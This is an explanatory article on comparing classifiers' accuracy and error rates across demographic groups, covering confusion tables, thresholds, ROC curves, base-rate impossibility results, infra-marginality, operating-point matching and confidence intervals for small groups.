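# Comparing classifiers on accuracy and error rates by demographic group: what makes the comparison fair

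## Error rates by group and what they are used to compare

A classifier is a rule or trained model that sorts cases into two classes. A court may use one to mark defendants as high or low risk, a hospital to pick out scans that show signs of cancer, and a police force to decide whether two photographs show the same face. Lenders and employers also use them. A classifier's mistakes can affect one demographic group more than another. Disaggregated evaluation checks for this by reporting the classifier's performance separately for each group.

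*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier example of this practice from outside machine learning, a 1998 US Food and Drug Administration rule that drug trials report their results by age, race and gender. The paper, presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the "model card", a one- or two-page record of a model's error rates by group and by intersectional subgroup (a group defined by two or more attributes, such as Black women aged 21 to 29). *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) then examined the choices an evaluator has to make, from which groups to compare to how to analyze the results.

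### The table of predictions and outcomes

All the error rates come from one small table. For example, a screening test for a disease is given to 200 people from a single group, 40 of whom have the disease. The test flags 32 of those 40 and 24 of the 160 healthy people.

| | Truly positive (ill) | Truly negative (healthy) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called positive | 32 true positives | 24 false positives | 56 |
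| Called negative | 8 false negatives | 136 true negatives | 144 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Six measures follow by division.

| Measure | How to work it out | In this group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct calls ÷ everyone | 168 ÷ 200 = 84% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | false positives ÷ all who are truly negative | 24 ÷ 160 = 15% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | false negatives ÷ all who are truly positive | 8 ÷ 40 = 20% |
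| Positive predictive value (PPV) | true positives ÷ all called positive | 32 ÷ 56 = 57% |
| Selection rate | all called positive ÷ everyone | 56 ÷ 200 = 28% |
| Base rate | all who are truly positive ÷ everyone | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |

The denominators of error rates deserve more attention than their names. In this case, 15% of healthy people get a false alarm, and 43% of the alarms are false. Both figures are correct because the first is a share of healthy people and the second is a share of people with an alarm. If a report gives just one of them and calls it an "error rate", readers have to guess which one it means.

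The evaluator then makes the same table for every other group and compares the rates. The gap is the difference between groups in one error rate. With more than two groups, it is usually the highest rate minus the lowest.

Evaluators identify "truly positive" people by a label, the recorded outcome that stands in for the truth, and the label may not be correct. A court's files, for example, show which defendants the police arrested again, not which ones offended again. Barocas and colleagues assume correct labels throughout their paper, but they acknowledge that a disaggregated evaluation is meaningless if the labels are wrong in unknown ways, however carefully it is designed.

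### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Many classifiers give each case a numerical score, and somebody picks a threshold above which a case counts as positive. The resulting false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) together make up the classifier's operating point. Raising the threshold cannot add positive calls, so the FPR falls or stays the same while the FNR rises or stays the same. Lowering it does the reverse.

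Changing the threshold can greatly change a group's error rates. In a worked example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a group with a base rate of 30% has an FPR of 9.3% and an FNR of 52.6% at a threshold of 0.50. At a threshold of 0.30, the same score produces an FPR of 26.9% and an FNR of 26.6% for that group. An evaluator who saw only these error rates might well think they came from two different classifiers.

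One way to choose the threshold is to weigh how bad each kind of error is. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, shows that if both errors are equally bad and the score is the true probability of a positive outcome, the best threshold is one half, which gives the fewest errors. If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, the best threshold rises to 0.8, because a positive prediction is worth making only when it is at least four times as likely to be right as wrong. The threshold is easy to calculate, but it is hard to agree on how much worse one error is than the other.

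Evaluators plot the true positive rate (100% minus the FNR) against the FPR at every threshold to get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A score that is no better than guessing gives a straight diagonal, and a good one gives a curve that bends toward the top left corner. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

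An evaluator can draw one ROC curve per group. According to *Plotting ROC curves by sensitive feature*, part of the manual for the free software library Fairlearn, if the curves coincide, the model ranks positives above negatives equally well in every group. If they diverge, the score separates the two classes better for some groups than for others. The curves describe the score, but people are affected by the decisions based on it, so the evaluator also needs each group's error rates at the threshold in use.

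### Why overall accuracy is not enough

The simplest problem with accuracy arises even when no groups are compared. In the screening example, a test that calls everybody healthy would be 80% accurate but would miss every ill person. *Classification* gives the similar example of a classifier that predicts, for each individual, no fatal traffic accident next year, which is nearly always right but has no value.

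Comparing classifiers across groups raises a second problem. Suppose 800 people belong to group X and 200 to group Y, and half of each group is truly positive. Classifier A has an FPR and an FNR of 10% in both groups. For classifier B, both rates are 5% in X and 30% in Y.

| Classifier, group | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
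| A, group X | 360 | 40 | 40 | 360 | 90% |
| A, group Y | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| B, group X | 380 | 20 | 20 | 380 | 95% |
| B, group Y | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70% |

Classifier A makes 80 errors in group X and 20 in group Y, while classifier B makes 40 in X and 60 in Y. Each makes 100 errors on 1,000 people, so both are 90% accurate and can't be distinguished by overall accuracy. Their selection rates are also the same, since both call exactly half of each group positive. But group Y is a fifth of the people and has three fifths of B's errors. The gap between the groups in each error rate is zero for A and 25 percentage points for B.

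This happens because overall accuracy is an average weighted by group size, and X has four times the weight of Y. The smaller a group is, the less its error rate affects overall accuracy. In an extreme example from Barocas and colleagues, a test set has 90 cases from one group and 10 from another. A system that is right about everyone in the first group and wrong about everyone in the second is still 90% accurate.

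Reporting accuracy by group would reveal the problem with classifier B, but not with every classifier. Suppose classifier C has an FPR of 15% and an FNR of 5% in group X, and an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 15% in group Y. It makes 80 errors in the group of 800 and 20 in the group of 200, so it is 90% accurate overall and in each group. But if a positive prediction means jail, an innocent member of X is three times as likely to be jailed as an innocent member of Y.

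### Who bears each kind of error

Whether that matters more than C's opposite gap in false negatives depends on what happens to people after they are classified. In a bail decision, a positive usually means that the classifier predicts the defendant will offend again. A false positive then harms a defendant who is jailed but would not have reoffended, while a false negative harms the victim of a crime committed by a defendant who was released.

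In medical screening, both kinds of error harm the patient, but not equally. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) contrasts the courtroom with cancer screening, where a missed cancer delays treatment and a false alarm leads to more tests. This perhaps understates the harm of a false alarm, since the next test may be a biopsy. Most patients would still consider a missed cancer worse, so the FNR is the first rate to compare across groups.

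In police face searches, the main concern is the false positive, which can get an innocent person arrested. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 for check fraud after a face recognition match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* covers a $10 million suit against the city of Fargo and a detective, filed by a woman whom US Marshals had arrested at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen such arrests in recent years. These cases don't provide a false positive rate for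 any group, because nobody has counted the searches that make up the denominator. A false negative in the same search leaves a suspect unidentified, which harms the victim and the investigation.

Even with the same technology, who is harmed by each type of error can depend on how it is used. Barocas and colleagues consider a face recognition system on an office door. A false positive lets a stranger in, which is a problem for the employer, while a false negative locks out an employee, who may feel singled out if it keeps happening. Mitchell and colleagues observe that in a surveillance system, the people watching may want a low FNR and the people being watched may want a low FPR. They advise listing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized and why.

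False positive rates (FPR) and false negative rates (FNR) should be reported in separate columns, because adding or averaging them implicitly weighs one person's jail time against another person's injury. The reader should also check which class the evaluator has named "positive". In hiring, the positive is normally the good outcome, so a false negative is a lost chance. In lending, the positive is often a default, so a false positive denies a sound applicant the loan. *Classification* calls this inversion a frequent source of confusion.

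A group with a true positive rate of 96% has twice the false negative rate (FNR) of a group with 98%, even though the two true positive rates look nearly equal. Barocas and colleagues therefore favor error rates over success rates. They also note that a gap can look small in percentage points and large as a ratio. For example, an FNR of 1% for women and 10% for non-binary people is a difference of nine percentage points, or a tenfold difference. It is safest to report the rates themselves so that readers can calculate either the difference or the ratio.

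### Comparing groups and comparing classifiers

People often confuse the question of whether a classifier treats groups alike with the question of which of several classifiers does so best. The first involves comparing one classifier's results across groups, while the second involves comparing the group results of two or more classifiers. Good evidence on the first question may be no evidence at all on the second.

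Error rates are hard to compare between groups because the people in them differ in more than their group. When the US standards agency NIST tested face recognition products in 2019, it found a higher FNR for images of Asian people than for images of Black or white people. According to Barocas and colleagues, NIST warned in its report that the time between the two photographs in each pair also differed by group and might explain the result. Even a real gap doesn't prove that the classifier was built badly. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that even the best possible model, fitted to representative data, will generally perform unequally where the groups' circumstances differ, and some fairness criteria conflict with others when base rates differ.

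Medicine has clearer rules for comparing tests. *QUADAS-C* (Yang, Mallett and colleagues, 2021), a checklist for studies that compare diagnostic tests, distinguishes measuring one test's accuracy from comparing two tests. A comparison calls for a study in which every participant takes both tests or is randomly assigned to one. Otherwise, one test may have been used on easier cases. Yet of 238 reviews of comparative accuracy from 2017, only two had planned or carried out a check for bias in the comparison itself.

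A fair comparison of classifiers by group requires testing them on the same people, with the same labels and the same group definitions. If one bail tool is checked against new arrests and another against new convictions, their error rates measure different things. For group definitions, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that datasets either use people's own account of their race or gender or clearly mark the labels as someone else's perception. The gap in error rates between groups may differ depending on which definition is used.

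Choosing the thresholds is harder because no setting is neutral. If two agencies have already fixed their thresholds, the evaluator can compare the classifiers at those thresholds. A hospital that can follow up 500 patients might set each classifier to flag 500. Another buyer might hold the overall FPR equal and compare the classifiers on the other measures. Any of these choices can be reasonable if the evaluator gives a reason for it and sets the thresholds before seeing the results, as the QUADAS checklists recommend.

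*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports a case in which most of the apparent harm to a subgroup came from comparing methods at different operating points. One method, which adjusts a classifier's output after training to reduce differences between groups, appeared to lower accuracy for the worst-off intersectional subgroup by 13.3 points. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, fell by 3.2 points.

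Even a fair comparison of gaps can mislead if it omits each group's error rate. A classifier with a 30% error rate in both X and Y has no gap, but its error rate is the same as classifier B's in Y and far higher in X.

### Differences that come from chance

All these rates come from a sample of people, and another sample would have given somewhat different rates. Sampling error is the part of the difference between the sample figure and the population figure that comes from who happened to be in the sample. Statisticians can't observe it directly, but they can estimate its typical size, called the standard error. Classifier B's 30% FPR in group Y is based on 100 truly negative people and has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Its 5% FPR in group X is based on 400 truly negative people and has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

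A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. The interval is roughly 21% to 39% for group Y and roughly 3% to 7% for group X. The usual confidence level is 95%. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) explains that if you drew 20 samples and computed an interval from each, on average 19 of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% describes the method, not the chance that any particular interval contains the true value.

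A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance would produce one at least that large less than one time in 20 when no real difference exists. Analysts often check whether the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, as in *Sampling errors and confidence intervals*, a guide from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The interval for B's 25-point gap runs from about 16 to 34 points, so the gap is significant. A significant gap may still be unimportant, because even a trivial gap will be significant in a large enough sample. A serious gap can fail the test if the sample is small, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that the groups fare alike. To show that two classifiers differ, the evaluator needs an interval for the difference between their gaps, even if one gap is significant and the other is not.

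## What theory shows about base rates and thresholds

Some differences in error rates would remain even if an evaluator could test everybody and chance played no part. If two groups have different base rates, a classifier that makes mistakes generally can't have the same PPV, FPR and FNR in both. The same classifier can also have a small gap in error rates between groups at one threshold and a large gap at another.

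### How the base rate affects the false positive rate

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the point about base rates with one equation. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. The classifier catches a share 1 − FNR of the pN people who are truly positive, so there are pN × (1 − FNR) true positives. It wrongly flags a share FPR of the (1 − p)N people who are truly negative, so there are (1 − p)N × FPR false positives. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Putting the two counts in that ratio and dividing by (1 − p)N gives:

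FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The screening test in the previous section had a base rate of 20%, a PPV of 57% and an FNR of 20%. With these values, the equation gives the test's FPR of 15%.

Now suppose a classifier has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group with base rate 50% | Group with base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 500 | 300 |
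| True positives | 350 | 210 |
| False positives | 233 | 140 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 700 |
| FPR | 46.7% | 20% |

A truly negative person in the group with the higher base rate is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as positive as one in the other group. The first group has more true positives, so at a fixed PPV it also has more false positives, and these are spread over fewer truly negative people.

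If the evaluator required an FPR of 46.7% and an FNR of 30% in both groups, the PPV in the group with the lower base rate would drop from 60% to 39%, and a positive call would mean something different in each group. A classifier that finds any true positives can have the same FPR, FNR and PPV in both groups only if the base rates are equal or it makes no false positives. In the second case, the PPV is 100% and the FPR is zero in both groups.

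In Chouldechova's court data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a risk score had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would make its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. This arithmetic is behind the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use.

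The equation also helps compare classifiers. If an evaluator tests two of them on the same people, p/(1 − p) is the same for both. Base rates may explain why each classifier has a gap, but they can't by themselves explain why one gap is larger. That difference must come from the PPVs and FNRs, which depend on how well each classifier's score separates the classes and on its threshold.

### Calibration and the average score

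Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no, and a similar conflict arises for them. A score is calibrated if about 30% of people who score 30% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The score must be calibrated within each group, truly positive people must have the same average score in both groups, and so must truly negative people. The last two conditions resemble equal FNRs and equal FPRs.

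Let a be the average score of the truly positive people in a group and b the average score of the truly negative people. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × a + (1 − p) × b. Rearranging gives b = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − a), which has the same base rate term as Chouldechova's equation. If truly positive people average 0.7 in both groups, truly negative people average 0.30 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.075 in a group with a base rate of 20%. When base rates differ, a and b can each be the same in both groups only if a is 1 and b is 0, which is perfect prediction.

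When base rates are equal, a score can meet all the conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. Giving everybody the shared base rate as their score meets them all, but such a score is useless because it can't distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: if a score nearly meets the conditions, either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The results hold for any way of assigning scores, including a judge's own estimates.

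Chouldechova points out that a well-calibrated score can have different PPVs in two groups at a given threshold, because the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in each group.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, coined the term "equalized odds" for having the same FPR and the same FNR in every group. Philosophers have since looked for a property weaker than calibration that is compatible with equalized odds. One candidate, base rate tracking, requires only that the groups' average scores reflect their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that it also conflicts with equalized odds, as one might expect because the algebra above uses only averages. But Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, showed that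 a different property they call Spanning, which follows from calibration, is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

### One threshold can produce unequal error rates

Kleinberg and colleagues did not say which condition to give up. Other researchers would give up equal error rates, and their argument began with police searches.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine that white drivers fall into two easily distinguished groups, one with a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the other with a 75% chance. For Black drivers, the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. This hit rate is the PPV of a search. The officers apply the same threshold to everyone,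 but an observer who saw only the hit rates would suspect that they search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

A double standard would show in how officers treat drivers at the margin, close to the search threshold, but the hit rate averages over everyone they search, including drivers far above it. This problem, called infra-marginality, can even reverse the apparent direction of discrimination. In another invented example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of "red" drivers with a hit rate of 39%, and 64% of "blue" drivers with a hit rate of 44%. Those figures fit equally well with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue, which disadvantages red drivers, and with thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue, which disadvantages blue drivers. Simoiu and colleagues then analyzed 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that comparing hit rates can also mislead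 in practice.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) extended the argument to the FPR and the other error rates. The expanded version (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example based on a health survey of about 15,000 US adults. Diabetes affects 11% of the Asian Americans and 9% of the white Americans. If doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, they screen 79% of the Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of the white Americans without it. The FPRs differ by 12 points even though doctors apply the same rule to everyone and the rule reflects the costs and benefits of a blood test.

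Doctors could close the gap by using a different threshold for each group. They would then not test some Asian patients with fairly high risk and would test some white patients with very low risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that for almost every set of risk distributions, the rule best for each patient will produce unequal false positive rates.

The FPR can also fall for reasons unrelated to better treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors begin to charge many more Black people with minor drug offenses, and that courts release these low-risk defendants before trial. Suppose courts had been detaining 100 of the 500 Black defendants who would not reoffend, an FPR of 20%. Adding 300 new defendants who would not reoffend lowers the FPR to 12.5%, even though the same 100 people are still in jail and 300 more have been arrested.

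### Why unequal error rates may still matter

The reply is that people bear the errors, whatever the threshold was. Chouldechova illustrates this with a sentencing rule that gives defendants classified as low-risk the minimum penalty and those classified as high-risk the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is then the FPR gap multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the FPRs are 46.7% and 20% and the maximum is 12 months above the minimum, people in the first group who would not reoffend serve 3.2 months more on average than those in the second. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that such people have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. The calculation doesn't apply to programs where a high-risk score brings extra help.

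The law article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* argues that a score with the same meaning in each group lets a judge know what to believe about a defendant, but that fairness usually concerns what the judge then does. It treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason to suspect unfairness, because the difference may come from biased data or compound an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in itself.

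Philosophers also disagree about which criteria fairness requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports Brian Hedden's view that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion fairness requires, since otherwise the same score would be different evidence for different people. Lily Hu objects that a score calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will still be miscalibrated for some of the many other groups they belong to, unless it is perfect. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Lazar and Stone, in the encyclopedia's account, call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. This last test is more practical because an evaluator can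 apply it by comparing classifiers.

Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds partly by the incentives it creates. Their method takes a finished classifier and changes some of its predictions, at rates that depend on the group, until the error rates match. Classifier B from the previous section has an FPR and an FNR of 5% in group X and 30% in group Y. If only its yes-or-no predictions are available, no adjustment can bring both rates in Y below 30%. The equalized version with the fewest errors reverses about 28% of the predictions in X at random, which raises X's error rates to 30%. Total errors go from 100 to 300 and nobody in Y is better off. Hardt and colleagues argue that the decision maker now bears the consequences of the poor predictions in Y and so has a reason to collect better data there. That may be true of a bank, which loses money on bad loans. But the adjusted classifier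 also harms the people in X whom it misjudges, and a court may lose nothing from its errors.

The infra-marginality argument needs accurate estimates of risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrest records can overstate the risk of groups that the police arrest more readily. They also show that calibration is a weak safeguard against discrimination. A bank that wants to avoid Black applicants can score everyone by zip code alone and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each zip code default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can turn down creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with high default rates. Comparing FPRs by group would reveal this, since the FPR here is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the bank refuses.

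An FPR gap is therefore a good reason to investigate a classifier, but neither the gap nor calibration is enough to establish whether the classifier is fair. Readers also need to know each group's base rate, PPV and both error rates, and whether another available classifier would produce better results for the group that fares worse.

### What the best possible predictor achieves

Pfohl and colleagues asked how error rates would behave if a model made the best possible use of its data. Their best predictor gives each person the true probability of a positive outcome, given the model's inputs. It is group-aware if those inputs include the person's group and group-blind if they don't. They distinguish four simple ways groups can differ.

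- **Covariate shift:** the groups have different characteristics, but the same characteristics carry the same risk. One group may be older, with equal risk at each age.
- **Outcome shift:** the groups have the same recorded characteristics, but the risk that goes with them differs because of something unrecorded, such as exposure to pollution.
- **Label shift:** the disease is more common in one group, but ill people look alike on the test in both groups, and so do healthy people.
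- **Presentation shift:** the disease is equally common in both groups but produces different signs.

The table shows which properties the best possible predictor is guaranteed to have in each case. Scores have the same meaning if people with equal scores are equally likely to be positive in both groups. A "no" means that even the best possible predictor may lack the property.

| Difference between groups | Same meaning, group-blind | Same meaning, group-aware | Equal error rates, group-blind | Equal error rates, group-aware |
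|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |

Using group membership in a predictor always gives a score the same meaning in every group, but does not guarantee equal error rates. Only under label shift will a group-blind predictor have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group at every threshold, and adding group membership can make those rates unequal.

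For example, suppose a test is positive for 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in both of two equally large groups, with base rates of 50% and 10%. A group-blind predictor with a threshold of one half predicts illness exactly when the test is positive, so its FPR and FNR are 20% in both groups. Its scores are misleading, though, because a positive test means an 80% chance of illness in the first group and a 31% chance in the second. A group-aware predictor corrects the scores, but since 31% is below one half, it predicts illness for nobody in the second group. Its accuracy there rises from 80% to 90%, but its FNR rises from 20% to 100%, so a hospital would want to lower the threshold.

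Pfohl and colleagues checked their results on simulated data, training each model on 50,000 cases and testing it on 20,000. Adding group membership as an input generally improved predictions except under covariate shift, where there is no theoretical reason to expect a benefit. It often lowered one of the two error rates and raised the other. It made little difference when group membership could already be inferred from the other inputs, because a model can then use that information without being given the group directly.

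They also used census survey data from California to predict whether workers earned more than $50,000 and whether people with lower incomes had public health insurance. Base rates for the income task ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people. For insurance, group membership improved predictions for nearly every racial and ethnic group, which suggests that people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of coverage depending on their group. The improvement for income was smaller. The causes behind real data are rarely fully known, so the census results can test whether a particular explanation fits but can't confirm the whole causal account.

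### Controlling for differences between groups

The same team proposes weighted evaluation to find out how much of a performance difference comes from the makeup of the groups. The evaluator chooses a variable to control for, such as age, and weights each person in the whole population so that the population's age mix matches the group's. The evaluator then compares the classifier's weighted performance in the population with its unweighted performance in the group.

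Suppose a classifier is wrong about 10% of people under 50 and 30% of people over 50, and half the population is over 50. Its overall error rate is 20%. In group Y, 80% of people are over 50 and the error rate is 26%. If the whole population had Y's age mix, its error rate would also be 26% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30%), so age accounts for the whole six-point difference. If Y's error rate were 35%, age would not explain the other nine points.

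The evaluator can control for all the inputs, the true label or the classifier's score, and each choice tests a different explanation. Differences in the inputs explained more of the performance differences in the income data than in the insurance data. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that a test using only predictions, labels and groups can't distinguish some situations that call for different judgments about fairness. The inputs add information, but the evaluator still has to know something about how the data arose.

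An explained difference may still be the developer's fault. The classifier in the example might do badly on people over 50 because its training data had too few of them, and controlling for age would hide that. Pfohl and colleagues give the same warning about models that fit poorly. They add that unrepresentative data can invalidate both ordinary and weighted comparisons. A hospital's records leave out ill people who never came in. If that happens more in one group, a score that looks equally reliable for every group in the records may not be equally reliable in the population.

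### Matching the operating points of two classifiers

Default thresholds can mislead a buyer comparing two classifiers. Software commonly calls a case positive when its score is above 0.5, but 0.5 need not mean the same thing in two models. When positives are rare in real life, a model trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases will usually give higher scores than one trained on the natural mix. That model makes more positive calls at the default threshold, so the two have different operating points even if they rank people equally well.

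The threshold affects the gap between groups as well as the rates. If it is so high that the classifier calls nobody positive, the FPR is zero in every group, and so is the gap. Any classifier can therefore look fair on the FPR if it rarely calls anyone positive, but it will then miss most of the people who are actually positive.

Two invented classifiers, D and E, show how the ranking can change. The population is the same as before, with 800 people in group X and 200 in group Y, and half of each group is truly positive.

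| Classifier and threshold | FPR in X | FPR in Y | FPR gap | Overall FPR | Overall FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D at 0.50 | 4% | 9% | 5 points | 5% | 42% |
| E at 0.50 | 18.5% | 26% | 7.5 points | 20% | 16% |
| D at 0.30 | 17% | 32% | 15 points | 20% | 16% |
| E at 0.70 | 4.5% | 7% | 2.5 points | 5% | 42% |

D seems fairer than E at their default thresholds, where its gap is smaller, only because it labels fewer people positive (315, compared with 520). When the evaluator lowers D's threshold until its overall FPR matches E's 20%, D's gap grows to 15 points, twice E's. When the evaluator instead raises E's threshold to match D's original FPR of 5%, E's gap is 2.5 points and D's is 5.

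Matching the overall FPR makes sense when false alarms are the main harm and the public will accept only so many. The evaluator should then also compare the FNRs, since a better classifier will catch more of the actual positives for the same number of false alarms.

Matching classifiers on selection rate makes sense when the budget for follow-up is fixed. The better classifier will then have fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. Its gap between groups may shrink partly for that reason, and that is a real advantage, not an artifact of the threshold. In the table, D at 0.30 and E at 0.50 have the same overall FPR, overall FNR and selection rate, but real classifiers will rarely match on all three.

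To match classifiers on how they weigh errors, the evaluator chooses a weight for each kind of error, uses the same weights for both classifiers, and picks the threshold that minimizes each one's total weighted error. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's bail example, a society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime should detain defendants whose risk is above 25%. If both classifiers' scores are calibrated, 25% is the right threshold for both. Otherwise, the evaluator has to find each one's best threshold separately, preferably on different cases from those used to report the error rates. The classifiers may end up with different overall FPRs, which is reasonable if a careful user would run them that way.

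*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that most fairness research on risk scores looks at decisions made with a fixed threshold, although some scores only inform a person's judgment. When nobody has chosen a threshold, the evaluator can compare the classifiers' whole ROC curves for each group. Plotting the FPR gap against the overall FPR makes this comparison easier. If one classifier has the smaller gap across the range anyone might use, the choice of threshold doesn't affect the ranking. If the lines cross, the evaluator should report where.

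### Why equal AUC does not settle the matter

Comparing the area under the ROC curve (AUC) in each group avoids the need to choose a threshold. But each AUC depends only on the ranking within that group, so the comparison doesn't show whether one group's scores are higher overall.

Suppose four truly negative people in group X have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and four truly positive people have scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The positive person has the higher score in 15 of the 16 positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 94%. Group Y has the same scores, each raised by 0.2, which leaves their order and the AUC unchanged. But at a threshold of 0.45, the FPR is 25% in X and 50% in Y, while the FNR is 25% in X and zero in Y.

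Corbett-Davies and Goel found this pattern in a model that predicts violent reoffending from court records in Broward County, Florida. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but the FPR was much higher for Black defendants at a threshold of 25%. They then made the model worse for Black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people into sets and giving everyone in a set its average score. The FPRs became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, where 0.50 is guessing, so a model can have equal FPRs and still predict very poorly for one group.

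Two groups can also have equal AUCs but differently shaped ROC curves. One curve may be higher at low FPRs and the other at high FPRs, so which group has the better error rates depends on the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel still consider the AUC a reasonable, if imperfect, summary of how well a score predicts within a group, because it adjusts for base rates.

### The size of the effects

This theory doesn't show how large the gaps are in practice. At a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30%, base rates of 50% and 30% put the FPRs 27 percentage points apart, but base rates of 31% and 30% put them only one point apart. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that almost all risk distributions lead to unequal FPRs, but the difference may be too small to matter. The theory also doesn't predict how often the ranking of real classifiers reverses, as it did for D and E, once an evaluator matches their thresholds.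 Measuring either requires tests on real data, with enough people in each group to distinguish a gap from chance.

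## How precisely a small group's error rate can be known

A large test set can contain very little evidence about one group's error rate. Only truly negative people can become false positives, so the sample size for a group's FPR is its number of truly negative people. Likewise, the sample size for its FNR is its number of truly positive people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 2%, the FPR is estimated from 980 people and the FNR from 20.

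*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) audits a classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos, using 790 clips grouped by language. Software could not identify the language of 74 clips, and only 12 of those were harmless. The other 62 were harmful, so they count only toward the FNR. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 harmless clips, an FPR of 16.7%. One more false positive would have raised it to 25%.

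Some evaluators calculate error rates only for groups with enough records. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) set the minimum at 30 truly positive and 30 truly negative records per group. That minimum is low, since three errors among 30 people give an error rate of 10% with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 26%.

### The Wilson interval

The simplest 95% interval for an error rate p measured on n people is p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]. The square root is the standard error, and 95% of a bell-shaped normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center. This normal interval works well in large samples, but for 2 errors among 25 people it runs from −2.6% to 18.6%, which includes impossible negative error rates.

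The formula goes wrong because it takes the standard error from the observed rate, which may itself be far from the truth. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, includes every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that goes with that true rate. If the true rate were 25%, the standard error for 25 people would be 8.7 points, and the observed 8% would be exactly 1.96 standard errors too low. The upper limit is therefore 25%. Solving for both limits gives:

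{p + z²/(2n) ± z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)]} ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 2 errors in 25, p is 0.08 and z²/n is 0.154. The center of the interval is (0.08 + 0.077)/1.154, or 13.6%, and the limits are 11.4 points on either side.

| Errors | Observed rate | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 25 | 8% | −2.6% to 18.6% | 2.2% to 25.0% |
| 80 of 1,000 | 8% | 6.3% to 9.7% | 6.5% to 9.8% |
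| 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.0% |

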